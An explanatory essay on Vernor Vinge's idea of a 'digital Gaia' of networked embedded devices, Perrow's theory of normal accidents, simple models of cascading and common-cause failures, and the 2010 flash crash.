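# Digital Gaia and fast cascading failures in networked automatic systems

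## What did Vernor Vinge mean by a digital Gaia, and why did it frighten him?

Digital Gaia is a name for all the small networked computers inside the world's objects, taken together as one system. Vernor Vinge, an American science-fiction writer and mathematician, used it for a future in which nearly every manufactured thing has such a computer and can exchange messages with the others. He thought the whole might one day amount to a superhuman intelligence. He also worried that a physical world that ran on such a network would be about as stable as a financial market. Computers of this kind now run routers, trains, solar inverters and much else, and automatic programs have traded on exchanges for decades, so real failures can now provide evidence for or against his worry.

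Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write. Three of his novels, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, *A Deepness in the Sky* and *Rainbows End*, won the Hugo Award, a major science fiction prize, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge* (2008). Outside fiction he is known mostly for the idea of the technological singularity, which the magazine's obituary, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), mentions first. The singularity is the point at which people create, or become, beings that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. Vinge argued in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) that people living before that point can't imagine what comes after it, just as a flatworm can't imagine opera.

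### The network

Vinge gave his fullest account of digital Gaia in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, a 2012 talk at the Singularity Summit. He defined it as the ensemble of the world's networked embedded microprocessors, and discussed it as one of several routes to greater-than-human intelligence. The others included ordinary artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification, in which a person works so closely with computers that the person becomes superhumanly intelligent. He put most of his hopes in another route, the Internet together with the hundreds of millions of people who use it.

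An embedded processor is a small computer built into another object to run it. Most households have many of them, though people rarely think of them as computers. A sensor turns something physical, such as heat, light or position, into a number the processor can use. An effector is a motor, valve, switch or similar part through which the processor changes something physical. A radiator thermostat has all three. Its sensor measures the room's temperature, its processor compares the reading with the temperature the owner wants, and its effector opens or closes the valve. If the thermostat is connected to a network, messages from outside the room can move the valve too. Cars already relied heavily on networked processors by 2008, when *Computational thinking and thinking about computing* repeated a description of a BMW as a network of computers.

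The devices that Vinge imagined were "not especially smart". Each would store its identity and position and communicate with its nearest neighbours, a few metres away. Messages could hop from neighbour to neighbour to reach any device in the connected network. Most devices would have some mix of sensors, and some would also have effectors. In places with few manufactured objects, free-floating devices would fill the gaps. In 2012, Vinge guessed that the world was about five percent of the way to having a processor in every artifact, though he hedged the number and gave no basis for it.

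Once such a network was in place, he said, one could say that reality would wake up. The name comes from Gaia, the Greek goddess of the earth. The scientists James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis had already used her name for their hypothesis that living things and their surroundings regulate each other as one planetary system, which keeps conditions on Earth steady. Vinge expected his version to lack that steadiness.

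### How the idea grew

Vinge did not at first treat digital Gaia as a separate route to the singularity. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that made the singularity famous, he listed four ways it might arrive: computers that are "awake", large networks that wake up along with their users, very intimate interfaces between people and machines, and biological improvements to the brain. He mentioned embedded devices only later in the essay, in a single sentence saying that if networking had spread into "ubiquitous embedded systems", people might feel that their artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened. Years afterwards, he confirmed to the interviewer Richard Marshall that he had mentioned digital Gaia only in passing in 1993, and said that giving it greater emphasis was one of the changes he would make.

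In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, notes for an audience of people who build and run computer systems, Vinge proposed that reality should be its own database. Every object would know what and where it was and could talk to nearby objects, and through them, in principle, to objects anywhere in the world. Cyberspace, as he put it, would leak into the real world. That September, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he asked what would follow if "fine-grained distributed systems" were aggressively successful, and he treated this as a separate path from artificial intelligence. In 2006 he wrote an essay for *Nature* on computing, looking ahead to 2020. Torrone, in *The creativity machine*, described the essay as being about what would emerge from using the Internet as a research tool.

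Vinge named digital Gaia as one of five scenarios in his contribution to *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. By his fairly loose test, the network would count as a superhuman being once it had become "sufficiently effective" to be considered one. He added that a digital Gaia would exceed human intelligence without resembling it, and would be hard to deny because the everyday world would have become so strange.

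In notes for a talk in July 2010, Vinge (2010) described digital Gaia as the extreme ubiquity of networked sensors, effectors and logic, in free-standing devices and inside people and all their artifacts. He now called it a clear-cut and credible path to the singularity. The notes don't mention financial markets, although the flash crash, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour, had happened only two months earlier. He did compare digital Gaia to animism, the belief that objects have spirits. He made the comparison again with the education writer John Moravec in *The Singularity and schools*, where he called digital Gaia probably the weirdest of all the possibilities and said that the networking of embedded processors was going "like gangbusters".

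### Pens, doors and markets

In the 2012 talk, Vinge said ironically that a digital Gaia would have "all the firm respectable stability that we currently associate with financial markets". He contrasted this with physical reality, of which people have a good mental model. He held up a ballpoint pen and pointed out that everybody in the room had a very good idea of what would happen if he let go. They also knew that the doors at the end of the room would still be there when he finished, even if they might be locked.

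The audience laughed. The praise was obviously sarcastic, four years after the 2008 financial crisis, but Vinge had introduced the remark as something he both believed and feared, and he then called such a world pretty evidently dangerous.

He did not explain the comparison, but the most natural reading starts with the door. A door with a mechanical lock stays as the last person left it, while one with a networked lock opens or stays shut according to messages that depend on software, other devices and what other people are trying to do. Share prices behave much more like the networked door. They have no weight or friction to hold them in place, and buyers and sellers set them from moment to moment, many reacting to one another. If enough of the physical world came to work this way, the model of reality that works so well for a falling pen would no longer be reliable.

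Vinge had said something similar in 2008, when he discussed Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book *The Black Swan* with *Locus*. Taleb divides nature into two imaginary countries. In Mediocristan, ordinary statistics work because no single event can dwarf the rest. In Extremistan, surprises, good or bad, can be of any size, and past data give little guidance. Vinge added that the more artifice and intelligence are involved, the deeper one is in Extremistan. By that reasoning, a digital Gaia would move doors, valves and vehicles from Mediocristan to Extremistan. Vinge did not make this connection in 2012, but it is the closest thing to a theory behind the joke.

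Vinge also said that if you "start gaming that world", you have a rather unusual situation. He again gave no example. Traders game a market by learning how its rules, or other traders' programs, respond to certain orders, and then placing those orders to get that response. Devices also follow rules, so somebody who learned them could presumably get a building or a road to do things its owners never intended, without going near it.

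Vinge made his strongest statement about digital Gaia when an audience member asked how the crowd of people on the Internet might reduce the risks of the other routes. He partly avoided the question, then said that digital Gaia was currently the route that "scares me the most". He said he had no opinion on how to cure the financial markets, and even less of one on how to grapple with digital Gaia.

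Digital Gaia may have frightened Vinge partly because humans might not be able to steer it. He told Marshall that the great virtue of intelligence amplification, the Internet route and biomedical improvement was that they gave humans a means of guiding the transition. He did not include digital Gaia in that group, and in his description nobody in particular is at the centre of it.

This is a thin argument. Vinge gives the fear a few sentences in a talk that spends much longer on crowdsourcing, and he offers no mechanism, worked case or estimate of how bad things might get. The fear deserves attention as a hypothesis from someone who had been thinking about the same idea for nearly twenty years, but no more credit than that until there is evidence for it.

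Vinge also saw benefits in the thing he feared. In the same talk he called digital Gaia in many ways a very good and very powerful sort of thing, and saw great profit in a more convenient world. He pointed out that making sense of an unfamiliar room is very hard for a robot, but that much of the problem can become trivial if objects give the robot clues about what and where they are. His mix of hope and fear is clearest in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, an interview for the science-fiction site io9 from around the time of his novel *The Children of the Sky*. Asked whether he now saw the singularity differently, he answered that physical reality was heading for "the same volatility as financial markets", then added that this could help people live together. He said economics already leads people to trust strangers thousands of miles away, and he expected that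 sort of trust to go further.

### Did Vinge say it would be fast?

In these talks, essays and interviews, Vinge never explicitly said that a digital Gaia would react quickly. His comparison with markets may suggest speed, since much modern trading takes place in fractions of a second, but the word he used was "volatility". In finance, volatility is the spread of price changes over a set period, usually their standard deviation. A market can be volatile for months without any single collapse that is too fast for the people watching it to follow. Vinge may have had the flash crash in mind in 2012, but he did not mention it, and "cure" sounds more like a reference to the long economic troubles that followed 2008.

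When Vinge wrote about speed, he was usually discussing the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In the 1993 essay, "suddenly" describes artifacts seeming to wake up. In September 2005 he defined a "hard takeoff" as a transition through the singularity that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, and he thought it very hard to be optimistic about one. Three years later he gave two reasons to expect one, in a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces. The first was the known potential of fast malicious code, for which he alluded to the Slammer worm, a self-copying program that spread rapidly across the Internet in 2003. The second was that early humans could change things much faster than other animals could. Slammer is a real example of events on a network outpacing its human operators, but Vinge used it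 to make a research experiment that transforms the world within hours seem plausible, and he did not discuss embedded devices there.

In one note, however, Vinge asked his USENIX audience to imagine the distributed scenario as an example of a slow transition, one that would take years and leave time to plan.

So speed is a reasonable inference, because devices that act on each other's messages without waiting for a person can do so faster than people can. But it needs its own evidence, and a case that shows only large swings doesn't show that they happened quickly.

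### The warning about identical parts

In the USENIX notes, Vinge also described a danger that he kept separate from his discussion of objects waking up. In "The Machines Stop", one of four scenarios he presented, civilisation loses all its computers. He did not mean the scenarios as forecasts. He advised against accepting any single grand projection, and suggested working out several credible futures and then watching for symptoms of each.

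Vinge thought software might cause a complete failure. He was certain that enormous service disruptions lay ahead, some from faulty software and some from deliberate attacks on it. But he had what he called an intuition that software would not cause a complete failure as long as many different software solutions were in use. That protection is missing where a great many machines run the same program.

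He was more worried about hardware. Because semiconductors are everywhere and certain semiconductor parts are identical wherever they occur, he saw the technology as a single failure point, something whose loss takes everything else with it. The obvious threat was an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can wreck electronics over a wide area. Vinge called the danger a matter of principle that went beyond pulse attacks, since whatever defeats one copy of a part may defeat every copy.

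Vinge thought people put up with this because they are happy to ignore a "catastrophic but unquantifiable risk" when the behaviour that runs it also brings ever more magnificent rewards. He wrote that this was true of computing, and in particular of embedded microcontrollers (processors with their memory and connections on the same chip) and networks of them. He considered embedded control an economic miracle that could make most goods "as cheap as dirt" and raise living standards far above anything in the past, but he thought it also put everyone "way out on a limb".

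Vinge's remedies were modest. He wanted to encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, which might save civilisation, though not many lives. He also wanted people to discuss the known threats without assuming they must be minor just because everyone needs the technology so badly.

This fear differs from the one of 2012. A volatile world keeps running but changes abruptly, while the world in "The Machines Stop" shuts down. No case so far comes close to such a shutdown, so the record can only show whether shared parts cause similar failures on a smaller scale.

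### Four claims that need no mind

Vinge presented digital Gaia as a path to superhuman intelligence, and many people reject this line of thought. The psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum for its 2008 report that he saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity, and Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, called himself a sceptic. In 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, probably the largest in the world at the time, and Norvig had seen none.

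None of this removes the danger, because faulty software can cause accidents without being awake. Markets are volatile without being superhuman beings in Vinge's sense. Even when Vinge imagined a future without the singularity, he expected spectacular accidents in fully automated systems. In 2007 he observed that human air traffic controllers occasionally run two aircraft into each other, but a bug in an automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at the same moment.

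With the question of a mind set aside, four claims remain that real failures can test:

1. Physical systems that networked processors run are volatile. They make large and unexpected jumps of a kind that the same systems did not make under older forms of control. This is what Vinge said outright in 2012 and to io9.
2. Disturbances in such systems spread faster than people can step in. This is the inference from markets, and failures that leave operators time to understand and respond would count against it.
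3. People can manipulate them from a distance, for profit or to do harm, by learning how the devices respond and feeding them what they respond to. Vinge's remark about gaming comes to this, as does his expectation in 2005 of deliberate attacks.
4. Machines that share a part can fail together because they share it. Vinge applied this to semiconductors and thought that varied software would prevent a total failure, so cases in which one piece of software is nearly everywhere are the hardest test of his optimism.

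## Why do networks of automatic machines fail fast and all together?

Vinge didn't explain how the failure he feared would happen. The American sociologist Charles Perrow had already offered a mechanism in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, though he was thinking mostly of things like nuclear power stations and chemical plants. His theory is about why some systems can fail suddenly and as a whole even when the people running them are careful. Critics have found real faults in it, mostly because he left its main terms vague. But simple arithmetic is enough to explain several of the processes behind such failures.

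### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow started from the partial meltdown in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve had stuck open. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, he counted four failures and thought the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together, they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. The operators could tell which command the valve had received but not its actual position, according to extracts from the book's second edition in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022).

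A system is interactively complex, in Perrow's terms, if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody expected and that operators can't see or quickly understand. This can happen because the parts share a component or because they are close together. In Perrow's example of closeness, an oil tanker's cargo tank and engine interacted though no designer had meant them to. The tanker grazed a sunken wreck near New Orleans, and the gash happened to be where the tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas and blew up.

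A system is tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly reaches the others, with little slack or time to step in. Its steps have to happen in a fixed order, and there is only one way to get the job done. Designers must also plan any buffers and substitutes in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise.

Perrow thought the combination of complexity and tight coupling made accidents unavoidable. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If one part gives way, others may follow, but people can easily understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it gets plenty of surprises but can cope by finding another teacher or putting off a decision. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so people don't have the time they need to work out what is going on.

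He called the resulting accidents normal accidents, or system accidents. He thought them inevitable because designers can't foresee every combination of failures. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failed parts and about 166 million possible sets of three, even ignoring order and timing. Safety devices add more parts that can fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

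By "normal" Perrow did not mean frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote.

Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for fast decisions from the centre, where people can see the whole system, but complexity calls for decisions by the operators closest to the trouble, because only they can make sense of small failures that interact. He knew of no clear way to have both, short of a massive and inefficient redesign. Conventional automatic control is fast, but it can carry out only responses that somebody thought of beforehand.

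### What Perrow's critics say

Perrow's best-known opponents, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied dangerous operations that seldom go badly wrong, such as aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. They argued that these "high-reliability organisations" avoid accidents through expertise, close attention to problems, backup staff and equipment, and front-line workers with the authority to act. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

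In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac et al., 2009), the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues argued that air traffic control is safe precisely because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers work in separate sectors with limited handovers, and keep aircraft far enough apart that somebody can correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert their planes. Leveson and her colleagues disagree with Perrow about a lot, but they think the safety of these fairly simple operations seems to support him.

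However, if people can always reply by reclassifying a safe system as loosely coupled, no safety record can count against the theory. Perrow acknowledged this problem in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He wrote that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, and he called this a "possible circularity".

Perrow's chart of industries doesn't match their accident records very well either. He placed aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner, yet airliners rarely crash and, as Leveson and colleagues point out, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining is much lower on the chart and has always been dangerous. Perrow could answer that he wasn't predicting frequency, and that most mining accidents are ordinary failures of a single component. That's fair, but then the main evidence is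 a few rare disasters, and it is hard to agree on which ones count. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of the second edition, presented Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger and the Exxon Valdez as perfect confirmation of his warnings. Perrow himself thought that none of the four was a system accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. He also wavered on Fukushima. Perrow (2011) gave it as an example of the kind of disaster that normal accidents produce, but a year later, in *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) wrote that it was not a normal accident, since the company had ignored warnings.

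A better test would measure complexity and coupling first and count accidents afterwards. Perrow cited one such study, by Wolf and Berniker in the petroleum industry, and said it supported and even extended his theory.

Even Three Mile Island has more than one explanation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) emphasizes years of minor anomalies that plant staff handled with improvised workarounds until these became standard practice. This explanation is compatible with Perrow's, but it makes the accident look much more preventable.

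Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when nothing keeps the parts of a system within safe limits, whether or not any part has failed. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every component did what its specification required. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. A backup engine would not have helped. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups add complexity, but they object that he wrote as if backups were the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling.

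This is the strongest of the criticisms, because it treats accidents as inevitable in particular designs, not in whole industries. Perrow came close to accepting it in 2012, when he recommended building systems from modules so that a failure in one would not spread to the rest, though he still thought some systems were too dangerous to exist. Leveson and colleagues concede that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so their use depends largely on whether anybody will pay for them.

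They also complain that Perrow treated coupling as one thing, when engineers distinguish several kinds. Four ways machines can fail together are simple enough to calculate.

### When each failure causes others

A cascade is a failure that spreads step by step, each failed part causing others to fail. Suppose that each failure directly causes R more on average. The first failure causes R others, those cause R² between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

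1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The average cascade is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. Increasing R by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, therefore makes the average cascade ten times as large.

Most cascades are much smaller than the average. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent chance events, then at R = 0.99 about 37% of initial failures cause no others. A few cascades reach thousands of failures and raise the average to 100. A long record of only small cascades is therefore weak evidence that large ones can't happen.

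If R is above 1, a cascade that doesn't die out early grows exponentially, as a computer worm does, until it runs short of parts to infect or overload. At R = 1.1, about 82% of cascades die out early, under the same assumption. A cascade's speed depends on how long each round takes. Fifty rounds last more than two days at an hour each, but only five seconds at a tenth of a second each.

Engineers use calculations of this kind for power grids. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) used real outage data from the Bonneville Power Administration, an American power agency. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) used simulated blackouts on a standard test grid, and tracked failed lines, lost supply and isolated junctions together. The grid was closer to the critical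 point, where R equals 1, when the calculation included how these failures affect one another. Tracking only one kind of failure may therefore make a system seem safer than it is.

### Corrections that arrive late

Many automatic machines use a feedback loop, in which a controller measures how far something is from its target, acts to reduce the gap and measures again. The loop can damp a disturbance or amplify it.

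Take a water tank whose level is suddenly 10 centimetres too high, and a controller that overcorrects a little, removing 1.2 times the error it has measured. Call the error at step t e(t). If the measurement is current,

e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2e(t) = −0.2e(t)

The error goes from 10 to −2, then to 0.4 and −0.08, and soon it is too small to matter. If the measurement is one step old, the equation becomes

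e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2e(t−1)

Now the error runs 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9, −10.1, −25.5. The controller keeps draining the tank after the level has fallen too low and filling it after the level has risen too high. The growth rate comes from solutions in which each step multiplies the error by a fixed number λ, which must satisfy λ² − λ + 1.2 = 0. Both solutions are complex numbers, which is why the error oscillates, and both have size √1.2, or about 1.095, so the swings grow by about 10% a step.

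Faster machines don't necessarily solve this. If the controller acts ten times as often on measurements that are just as old, the delay is ten steps long, and the error settles only if each correction removes less than about 15% of the measured error. Adding more controllers can also hurt. Ten devices that each remove a cautious 12% of the same error will together remove 120% of it, the same overcorrection as before.

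Real controllers can allow for delays if their designers know about them. But *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that many accident scenarios arise because a controller has a wrong or outdated model of what it controls.

### One fault in a thousand devices

Machines can also fail together without affecting each other. In a common-cause failure, many machines fail because they share one faulty component, setting or input.

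Suppose 1,000 devices each have a 1% chance of failing on any day. On average, 10 fail per day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the daily number tends to be from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Days with more than 20 failures are rare. Now suppose they all rely on one component with a 1% chance of failing each day. The average is still 10, but on any day either all the devices fail or none do, and the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 100.

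The second arrangement usually looks safer, because it has a 74% chance of getting through a 30-day month without a failure.

Backups are also less reliable when one cause can disable both a device and its backup. If two devices each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, both will be down 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both, both will be down about 1 time in 900. Perrow cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that engineers kept adding components to guard against shared failures, and that the added complexity was a main source of those failures.

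Common-cause failures and cascades are easy to confuse because both can disable many machines at nearly the same time, but their remedies differ. Cutting the links between machines can stop a cascade, but it doesn't help machines that already contain the same fault. The remedy for a shared fault is variety among the machines, which Vinge was counting on in software. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of shared components in construction software, treats reliance on the same component as a form of coupling, but not as proof that a failure in one application would spread to another.

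### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009; published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues worked out what this mutual dependence does in an idealised case.

The model has two networks of equal size, with random links inside each. Each node is paired with one in the other network, and it works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. When some nodes fail at random, others are cut off from the main cluster and stop working. Their partners then stop too, which cuts off more nodes, and failures pass back and forth between the networks until they stop spreading or no nodes are left working.

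Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node, and P the share still working at the end. For two networks with the same k, the result comes down to a small change in one equation:

One network: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

Two interdependent networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The square is there because a node now needs a connection to the main cluster in both networks. When P is small, the right-hand side is about pkP for one network, so the working cluster can shrink smoothly to zero. For two networks it is about pk²P², which shrinks much faster than P. A small working cluster therefore can't sustain itself, and the system goes straight from a fairly large cluster to none.

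With four links per node, a single network falls apart only after losing 75% of its nodes, while the interdependent pair collapses at about 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the pair's nodes still work, and just after it almost none do. A single network with the same damage would have 54% working. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which protect a single network against random failures, lose this advantage in a pair, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

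"Abrupt" here means that a little more damage makes an enormous difference, not that the collapse is quick. The model doesn't specify how long each round of a cascade takes, and the number of rounds rises near the threshold.

Physicists have since produced this kind of collapse in the laboratory, so the mathematics describes at least one real system. *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* (2024) describes experiments on paired superconducting networks, in which current flows within each network and heat passes between them. A part that stops superconducting gives off heat, which can make parts of the other network stop too. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (2026) reports that the networks lost superconductivity gradually when the heat's effects had a short range and abruptly when the range was longer.

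Infrastructure resembles the model much less. Real power lines follow geography, many computers have batteries, and a power station doesn't necessarily stop when it loses contact with a control centre. The *Nature* version of the paper gave the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 as an example. According to Scienceline's *Catastrophic cascades* (2011), that blackout began when a felled tree knocked out a transmission line from Switzerland, and it cut power to 56 million people. Failures can spread through overloaded power lines without a second network, so the blackout is weak evidence for the model's mechanism.

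### Links that stop a cascade

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested the idea on a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes. They coupled it to a simulated communication network and made 5% of the nodes fail at random. In a version of Buldyrev's model, every added connection between the networks made the grid less robust. The researchers then added the physics of power flow and let a control centre use the communication network to measure overloads and reduce supply or demand in time. With these changes, more coupling made the grid more robust, even when power cuts could disable some of the communication nodes. Coupling did harm only in an extreme version, where losing a communication node immediately shut down the generators and cut off the customers at that point.

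These are also simulations, and their control centre chooses the best available action, which real control centres may not do. Modelling realistic power flows didn't always make the grid look safer, either. In a separate comparison without a communication network, it made the grid look much more vulnerable than a simple contagion model did. But the results do show that a model will make links look harmful if it includes only harmful ones.

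Links between networks can also share load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled networks in which each node holds a limited load and passes it to its neighbours when overloaded. Raising the share of nodes with a link to a second network from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a large cascade in the first network by 70%, because the second could absorb the excess. Beyond a certain point, more links raised the risk again, because they let overloads spread from the second network and added capacity, which meant more load to feed a cascade. Even links that protected one network could make larger cascades possible across the two together.

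Connections also help with repairs, since the network that carries a fault can carry the warning and the fix. *What Is Under the Hood?* describes the construction industry, where firms are exposed to the same faults because they rely on the same software components. But the firms are only loosely connected as organisations, which is likely to slow a coordinated repair.

The date change in 2000 was an accidental test of some of this. Many computers and embedded chips stored years as two digits, and people feared that they would fail together when the date changed. Some did fail, including cash machines, traffic lights and equipment at power plants, but Perrow noted that the failures stayed isolated and caused no catastrophe. He gave much of the credit to the enormous repair effort beforehand, but he also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought.

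## What happened in the flash crash of 2010, and do markets still break this way?

Vinge compared a digital Gaia with financial markets, and the flash crash is the best-known case of a market breaking within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, broad American share indexes fell 5 to 6% in about four and a half minutes, leaving them 9 to 10% below where they had opened. They had recovered most of that sudden fall by about three o'clock. No news explained either movement. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called the speed and scope of the decline and recovery unprecedented.

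The SEC regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Staff from the two agencies investigated together and released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Much of the later argument is about whether they got the cause right.

### The afternoon of 6 May

A futures contract commits two parties to a trade at a set price on a later date. The E-Mini S&P 500 is a future on an index of 500 large American companies. The two sides settle in cash rather than shares, at $50 for each point the index has moved. One contract was worth roughly $55,000 on the day of the crash. A fund that owns shares can sell E-Minis as a kind of insurance, because it makes money on the contracts if the index falls, which offsets losses on its shares.

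At 2:32 p.m., New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used an automatic program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, and the staff report noted that the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

Traders were already worried about government debt in Europe, and Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, told the senators that one key measure of volatility had reached 61% above the previous day's level. Liquidity, the ease with which people can trade in quantity without moving the price much, was also falling. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell and earn the small gap between the two prices. They avoid holding much of anything for long. By 2010 the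 most active firms in this business were high-frequency traders, whose programs send and cancel orders within thousandths of a second.

At first these firms bought what Waddell & Reed was selling. So did arbitrageurs, who profit when the same thing has two prices. They bought the cheap E-Minis and simultaneously sold the equivalent shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the share market.

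The high-frequency firms then started to sell what they had bought. By the last seconds before the bottom, they were mostly trading with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, according to the staff report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The staff compared this to a game of hot potato. The market had little liquidity despite the high volume. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

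With so few buyers, small sales moved the price a long way. In the last half-second or so, the E-Mini fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, on sales of 1,100 contracts, according to testimony by Duffy (2010), executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, because further automatic sales would have pushed the price beyond a preset range. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. The E-Mini reopened at 1,056.75 and was at 1,097 three minutes later.

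Many individual shares fell furthest after the futures had started to recover. Automatic trading systems at many firms had paused when prices moved too far, and the firms had to decide whether the prices were real before restarting the systems. Meanwhile, the falling prices set off stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a share drops below a certain level. There were few genuine buyers for these orders, and some were filled at "stub quotes", which are quotes to buy or sell at absurd prices that market makers posted only because they had to quote something.

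Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Some sellers' stub quotes were absurdly high, and Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 most prices had returned to sensible levels.

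### How the sale could feed itself

The 9% rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are many willing buyers. It fails when much of the trading is intermediaries reselling what the program just sold, because then the program's own sales raise its next target.

Suppose that other people trade B contracts a minute for their own reasons, and that each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in all, counting the original sale and every resale. If V(t) is the volume in minute t, then

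V(t+1) = B + 0.09m × V(t)

Here 0.09m plays the same role as R in the arithmetic of cascades. If nobody resells, m is 1 and volume settles at about 1.1 times B. If m is 10, it settles at ten times B, and if m is above about 11, it keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or somebody intervenes. This sketch leaves out prices, and the true m is unknown, but a high m is quite plausible when firms trade 27,000 contracts and end up with 200 more.

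The loop also had a delay, because the program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, those sales were only 4.5% of the current minute's volume, so the program's share of the market could shrink just when it was selling fastest.

### Was one order enough?

CME Group replied to the staff report the next day. It argued that the order was legitimate and much too small to have caused the crash. The order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded on 6 May. Waddell & Reed made less than 5% of the sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but nothing in the staff report contradicts these figures. According to the staff, Waddell & Reed had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which leaves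 about 40,000 sold during the recovery.

The 1.3% is still a poor measure of the order's importance, because most of the 5.7 million contracts went from one intermediary or short-term trader to another. It is more useful to compare the order with the number of contracts such traders were willing to keep. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by how they had behaved over the three days before the crash. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders and a much larger group as ordinary market makers. The high-frequency traders' combined position never went above about 4,000 contracts, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000, less than a twelfth of what Waddell & Reed wanted to sell.

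Kirilenko and colleagues are better known for finding that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices collapsed. They used a regression to relate these firms' purchases, second by second, to current and recent price changes. The relationship was the same on 6 May as before, but it changed for ordinary market makers. I don't think this result clears even the high-frequency firms themselves of blame, though people sometimes read it that way.

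On ordinary days, these firms bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, at least over a few seconds. Trading this way does more damage when hardly anyone else is buying. Shortly before the pause, the firms quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped sharply.

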